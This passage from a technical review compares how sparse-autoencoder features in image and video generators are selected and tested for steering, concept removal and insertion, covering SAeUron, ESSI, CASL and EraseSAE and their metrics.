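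This control is a weak test of the feature's direction, because its failure rate equals the classifier's error rate on unmodified pictures for every style in both models. The wrong feature apparently had no effect, perhaps because it rarely fired strongly enough to trigger the intervention. If so, the comparison shows that features for other styles rarely fire strongly, but not that the right feature's direction works better than another change of equal size. Applying a random direction at the same positions would test that.

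The results also vary widely around the averages. In SANA-Sprint, the chosen dictionary suppressed mosaic in every picture but neon lines in only 2.5%. In Nitro-1-PixArt, the chosen dictionary suppressed mosaic in 32.5% of pictures and neon lines in 90%. Xu and colleagues chose each model's dictionary using the same pictures on which they report its success, so these results are also somewhat circular.

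A third test, on detecting nudity, relies on human judgement. People labelled generated pictures as nude or non-nude by what was visible in them, and Xu and colleagues used 77 of these pictures to pick the one feature out of 18,432 that best separated the two groups. On 118 pictures of other scenes, the feature scored a nude picture higher than a non-nude one 98% of the time. This result isn't circular, because they chose the feature on one set of pictures and tested it on another. However, the test covers only when the feature fires, and they didn't steer with it.

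### What activates a feature and what it writes

Better retrieval did not protect the surroundings. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because visual centroids reflect only when a feature fires, not what its decoder direction adds.

Steering also applies a feature under conditions not found in the patches that activate it. Normally, a feature fires at only some positions, alongside other features, and with a strength that depends on the picture. In the benchmark, the program adds it at every marked position and every step, at a strength unrelated to its usual activation. A feature that fires on red silk might add redness at its normal strength, but a silky sheen or a blurred patch at ten times that strength.

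Two of the dictionaries for Nitro-1-PixArt show how poorly the usual quality measures predict steering. The mean-centred TopK SAE explained 97.3% of the variance and had 18,189 features in its search index, but its gain with contrastive retrieval was 18.5. The L1 SAE without centring explained 93.5% and had 1,583 features in its index, yet its gain was 22.6. A very small index does seem to hurt steering, since the three dictionaries with the fewest searchable features were the weakest in every setting. Above that size, more features meant more candidates with good patches, but not necessarily a better steering direction.

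*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the gap more directly, in language models. It gives each feature two scores based on the 20 words that the feature's decoder direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating words that are on this list. The output score measures how much turning up the feature on a neutral prompt raises the model's preference for a word on the list. Few features in two Gemma models scored high on both.

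One feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had been the previous word. Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair. Someone who looked only at activating examples would have chosen the first feature for steering and dismissed the second.

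Arad and colleagues report that steering improved two to three times after they removed features with low output scores. The threefold figure comes from comparing their result with an earlier team's on a standard steering benchmark. Filtering raised their own score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (1.2 times as high).

Other output checks also help. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks features by how much they change a language model's confidence in its next word. In three models, this selection beat both the output score and no selection. *From Input to Output* (2026) filters features using descriptions of both what activates them and what they cause. This filter improved steering by 23.2% over no filter and by 30.5% over the output score. These figures imply that the output score alone did slightly worse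 than no filter in that test, so a single measure of a feature's effect isn't always reliable either.

Researchers could select an image generator's features by their effects, even though the generator has no list of promoted words. They could retrieve the ten best candidates for "red dress", steer with each on a few practice prompts, and use a judge other than SigLIP 2 to choose the feature that adds red with the least change elsewhere. They could then check that choice by steering with the feature on new prompts and comparing the results with those from a few random directions.

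## Removing and inserting a named concept as a test of features

D-Scope's main benchmark tests whether a feature can add something to a picture, such as red to a dress. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, argues that a good feature should also be able to remove what it adds. For example, turning down a feature that represents dogs should remove the dog from a picture that would otherwise contain one, and turning it up should add a dog to a picture that would otherwise have none. Baker starts from a named concept, searches a dictionary for matching features and tests the same features for both removal and insertion.

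### Removal in SAeUron

Cywiński and Deja developed the removal half of this test in *SAeUron*, which uses SAEs to stop Stable Diffusion from drawing a chosen object or style. Like RIEBench, it ranks features by their share of the total activation, but it compares that share between images of the concept and images of other concepts. During generation, it multiplies the activations of the top features by a negative number wherever those features are unusually active.

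Their benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, has 20 objects and 50 styles. Removal succeeds if a classifier no longer recognises the target object in images generated from prompts that include it. The study also uses classifiers to test whether other objects and the styles are still recognisable, and FID to measure image quality. The table compares two versions of the study with two methods that use no SAE. UCE rewrites the model's attention weights, and SEOT edits the encoding of the prompt.

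| Method | Target objects removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 182.0 |
| SAeUron, earlier version | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 61.4 |
| SAeUron, latest version | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 62.2 |
| SEOT | 23.3% | 95.6% | 82.7% | 62.4 |

UCE has the best removal score but ruins most of the other pictures. Between the two versions of SAeUron, removal fell by 5 percentage points while the share of styles kept rose by 19. This was a clear improvement, but a test of removal alone would have shown only the decline. Styles were easier to remove than objects. The latest version removed 95.8% of styles and kept 99.1% of the others.

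Cywiński and Deja had more trouble removing a concept when they wanted to keep closely related ones. For example, *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same feature in SAeUron's dictionary was the most active for both cats and dogs at 10 of the 50 denoising steps. Turning it down to remove dogs would probably damage cats too.

### Why one number isn't enough

Suppose four features are candidates for "dog", and someone turns each one down. The numbers are invented.

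| What turning the feature down does | Dogs removed | Cats kept | Image quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| spoils every image | 99% | 3% | 10 |
| removes all furry animals | 96% | 15% | 90 |
| removes dogs | 92% | 96% | 90 |
| nothing | 1% | 97% | 92 |

A test that measures only removal ranks the first feature highest, because removing it smears the image so badly that no classifier can find a dog. Adding image quality reveals this damage but still ranks the furry-animal feature above the real dog feature. Only the column for cats shows that the dog feature is the better of those two. A test that measured cats and image quality but not removal would favour the feature that does nothing.

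Baker also notes that noise would get a perfect removal score and an unchanged picture would get a perfect retention score, and therefore averages the two. Doing nothing scores about 50%. When Cassano and colleagues tried their own method on SDXL Turbo, it removed 63.6% of target objects but kept only 45.2% of the others, for an average of 54.4%, barely above the score for doing nothing.

Average retention can also hide damage to a closely related concept. If removing dogs also destroyed every cat but left the other 18 objects in UnlearnCanvas untouched, average retention would still be 18/19, or about 95%. Related concepts therefore need separate scores.

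### How ESSI selects features

Baker used the SDXL Turbo dictionaries that Surkov and colleagues had trained, mostly the one for down.2.1. The search for a concept has five steps:

1. SDXL Turbo generates 25 images of each of the 20 objects, and a segmentation model, SAM 3, marks where the object is.
2. The program ranks the features with SAeUron's score, but only over the marked regions, so a shared background doesn't count.
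3. A linear classifier learns to tell patches inside the object from patches outside it, using only the top $k$ features. The program keeps the smallest $k$, up to 64, that reaches 95% of the accuracy possible with all features.
4. A second classifier, which reads the block's raw activations, sets the removal strength. The program chooses the weakest edit after which at most 5% of the patches that used to look like the object still do.
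5. For insertion, it chooses the weakest edit that makes 95% of another object's patches look like the target.

The third step could select poor features for small objects. If an object covers 8% of the patches, a classifier that always predicts "outside" is right 92% of the time. A classifier that uses all features might be 96% accurate, so the target would be 0.95 × 96% ≈ 91%, and even a useless feature would pass.

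Removal and insertion change the activations in different ways. With $z_i$ for a selected feature's activation, $\bar\mu_i$ for its average on images of the concept, $\nu_i$ for its average on the SAE's training data and $f_i$ for its decoder direction, the edits to a block's output $h$ are

$$\text{removal: } h' = h - \sum_i (z_i - \gamma\bar\mu_i z_i)\, f_i, \qquad \text{insertion: } h' = h + \alpha\sum_i \nu_i f_i$$

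If $z_i$ is 4, $\bar\mu_i$ is 0.5 and the strength $\gamma$ is −2, removal changes the activation from 4 to −4. Removal does nothing where a feature is inactive, so removing a feature that never fires on sandwiches can't damage images of them, however crude its decoder direction is. Insertion adds the direction whether or not the feature would have fired, so it tests the direction's effect more directly.

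The search generates no images beyond those in the first step and takes about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's, which generates and classifies images for many combinations of settings. But ESSI's best results below use a removal strength that Baker found by generating images. With that step included, ESSI's search takes about eight times less computation than SAeUron's.

### Removal results

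The test set has 1,000 images, one of every object in every style, all generated from a single seed. For each removed object, Baker regenerated all 1,000 and scored them with classifiers retrained on SDXL Turbo's images. FID compares the edited images with the unedited ones, so even a perfect removal wouldn't score zero. "Adaptive" is an older method from work on language models that repeatedly retrains a classifier, each time on fewer features.

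| Selection method | Target objects removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 15.1 |
| ESSI | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 10.4 |
| Adaptive | 69.4% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 8.9 |
| CASL, block mid.0 | 25.4% | 73.8% | 72.0% | 79.4 |

SAeUron's selection removed the most, but it also had the most thorough search. For each object, Baker tried 56 combinations of strength and number of features for SAeUron, but only seven strengths for ESSI. The search used the same 50 styles as the test. When the strength was set automatically instead of by search, removal dropped to 72.2% for SAeUron and 67.6% for ESSI.

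The averages across objects hide complete failures. ESSI's mean of removal and retention was at least 0.99 for 12 of the 20 objects but only 0.51 for humans, which means nearly all the people remained.

### Insertion results

To test insertion, Baker took a picture of each object, such as a bear, and added another object's features inside the bear's outline. The metric is the editing precision ratio from *CASL*, which here is the change in the classifier's score for the target object divided by the average change in its scores for the other 19. An edit that changes all 20 scores equally has a ratio of 1.

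ESSI reached 2.64 with its removal strength reversed, the highest score in the comparison. With the automatic insertion strength, it scored 1.99, behind SAeUron at 2.59 and Adaptive at 2.48, so the ranking depends on the strength. A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean the insertion succeeded, because the classifier's score for "dog" can rise a lot without a recognisable dog appearing. The share of edited pictures classified as dogs would be easier to interpret.

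The results for single objects are the best argument for testing both directions. These are for ESSI with the strength from the image search:

| Object | Average of removal and retention | Insertion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.99 | 5.35 |
| statues | 1.00 | 4.57 |
| humans | 0.51 | 2.60 |
| sandwiches | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| rabbits | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Across all 20 objects, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.08. The rabbit features remove rabbits almost perfectly, but they did not raise the ratio above 1 at any of the three insertion strengths. Perhaps they represent something a rabbit needs, such as long ears. Removing the ears may stop a classifier from recognizing a rabbit, but adding them to a bear does not make it a rabbit. Each ratio comes from only 19 pictures, so some of these differences may be noise.

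### Measures for faces and video

*CASL* tests only whether an edit adds the right attribute to a picture, usually of a face. Besides the precision ratio, it reports CLIP similarity to the description, LPIPS, and how closely the edited face matches the original according to ArcFace, a face-recognition model. For smiles, the editing method MasaCtrl had the highest CLIP similarity, 0.204 against CASL's 0.192. But its ArcFace similarity to the original person was only 0.193, compared with 0.566 for CASL, so judging by CLIP similarity alone would again have favored the more destructive edit. CASL may have done poorly in Baker's test because its developers designed it for other models and evaluated it mainly on faces.

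*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed concepts from two video generators, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. One test removed each of five celebrities in turn. A face detector measured how often the removed celebrity was still recognisable and how often the other four were. The second rate directly measures damage to related concepts.

| | CogVideoX | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|
| recognition before any edit | 63.4% | 67.1% |
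| target after removal | 8.0% | 19.2% |
| the other four after removal | 58.6% | 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues judged overall quality by comparing each frame's structure with the unedited video (SSIM) and checking whether objects stayed recognisable and subjects stayed consistent from frame to frame.

Subtracting a concept's features can remove only part of the concept. When Wang and colleagues did this for nudity in HunyuanVideo, the detection rate fell from 68.1% to 51.3%. It fell to 7.1% when they instead used the features only to mark where the concept was, then steered those regions with a second prompt describing a harmless alternative. These results are good evidence that the features locate the concept, but much weaker evidence that their decoder directions produce it. Setting all activity in the marked regions to zero lowered the rate slightly further, to 6.6%, but structural similarity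 (SSIM) dropped from 65.7 to 53.5.

### What a successful edit leaves open

When a feature passes both tests with little damage elsewhere, it very probably helps cause the model to draw the concept. Comparing it with a set of random features edited at the same strength would make the case stronger, but Baker's comparison doesn't include one.

Passing this test doesn't establish that a feature has a single meaning. A feature that represents both dogs and wolves could be used to remove dogs and insert something doglike without affecting the other 19 objects in UnlearnCanvas. The test wouldn't show that the feature also represents wolves, because UnlearnCanvas has no wolves.

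The tests also score a set of features together, so if ESSI selects ten and only one affects the concept, the other nine share its score. Turning features down one at a time would identify some of those that have no effect, but it would miss features that can substitute for each other. If either of two features is enough to produce a dog, removing one has no effect and both look useless. Results on faces from *CASL* suggest that concepts often spread over several features. The best single feature recognised smiles with 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and the best 16 reached 99%. But editing with more features made the edits less precise, so the best set for detecting a concept may not be the best for changing it.

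Cassano and colleagues use labels during training to tie each concept to one feature. Intervening on these single features removed 94.7% of objects, compared with 87.2% for SAeUron's published dictionary in their rerun, and did less damage to other objects and styles. But this training changes the dictionary to suit the test, so the result doesn't show how good an ordinary SAE's features are. Even with the labels, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature at 10 steps.

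A failed removal is also hard to interpret. Cassano and colleagues used an SAE from Surkov and colleagues and removed only 13.9% of objects from SDXL Turbo's images, while Baker removed up to 93.7% with dictionaries from the same research. The choice of features, block and strength probably explains more of this gap than the difference in classifiers, because the original object classifier was right on 91% of SDXL Turbo images in Baker's check. ESSI's failure to remove humans may likewise mean that SDXL Turbo generates them largely in other blocks.

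Finally, the test covers only concepts that someone has listed. ESSI selects at most 64 features for each of 20 objects, so it can test no more than 1,280 of the 5,120 features in down.2.1. At least three quarters of the dictionary goes untested, including any features that people can recognise but have no usual name for, like the wavering bells in MusicGen. Researchers could test some of these by picking features at random, editing a few pictures with each one, and asking people what changed before anyone chooses a name.
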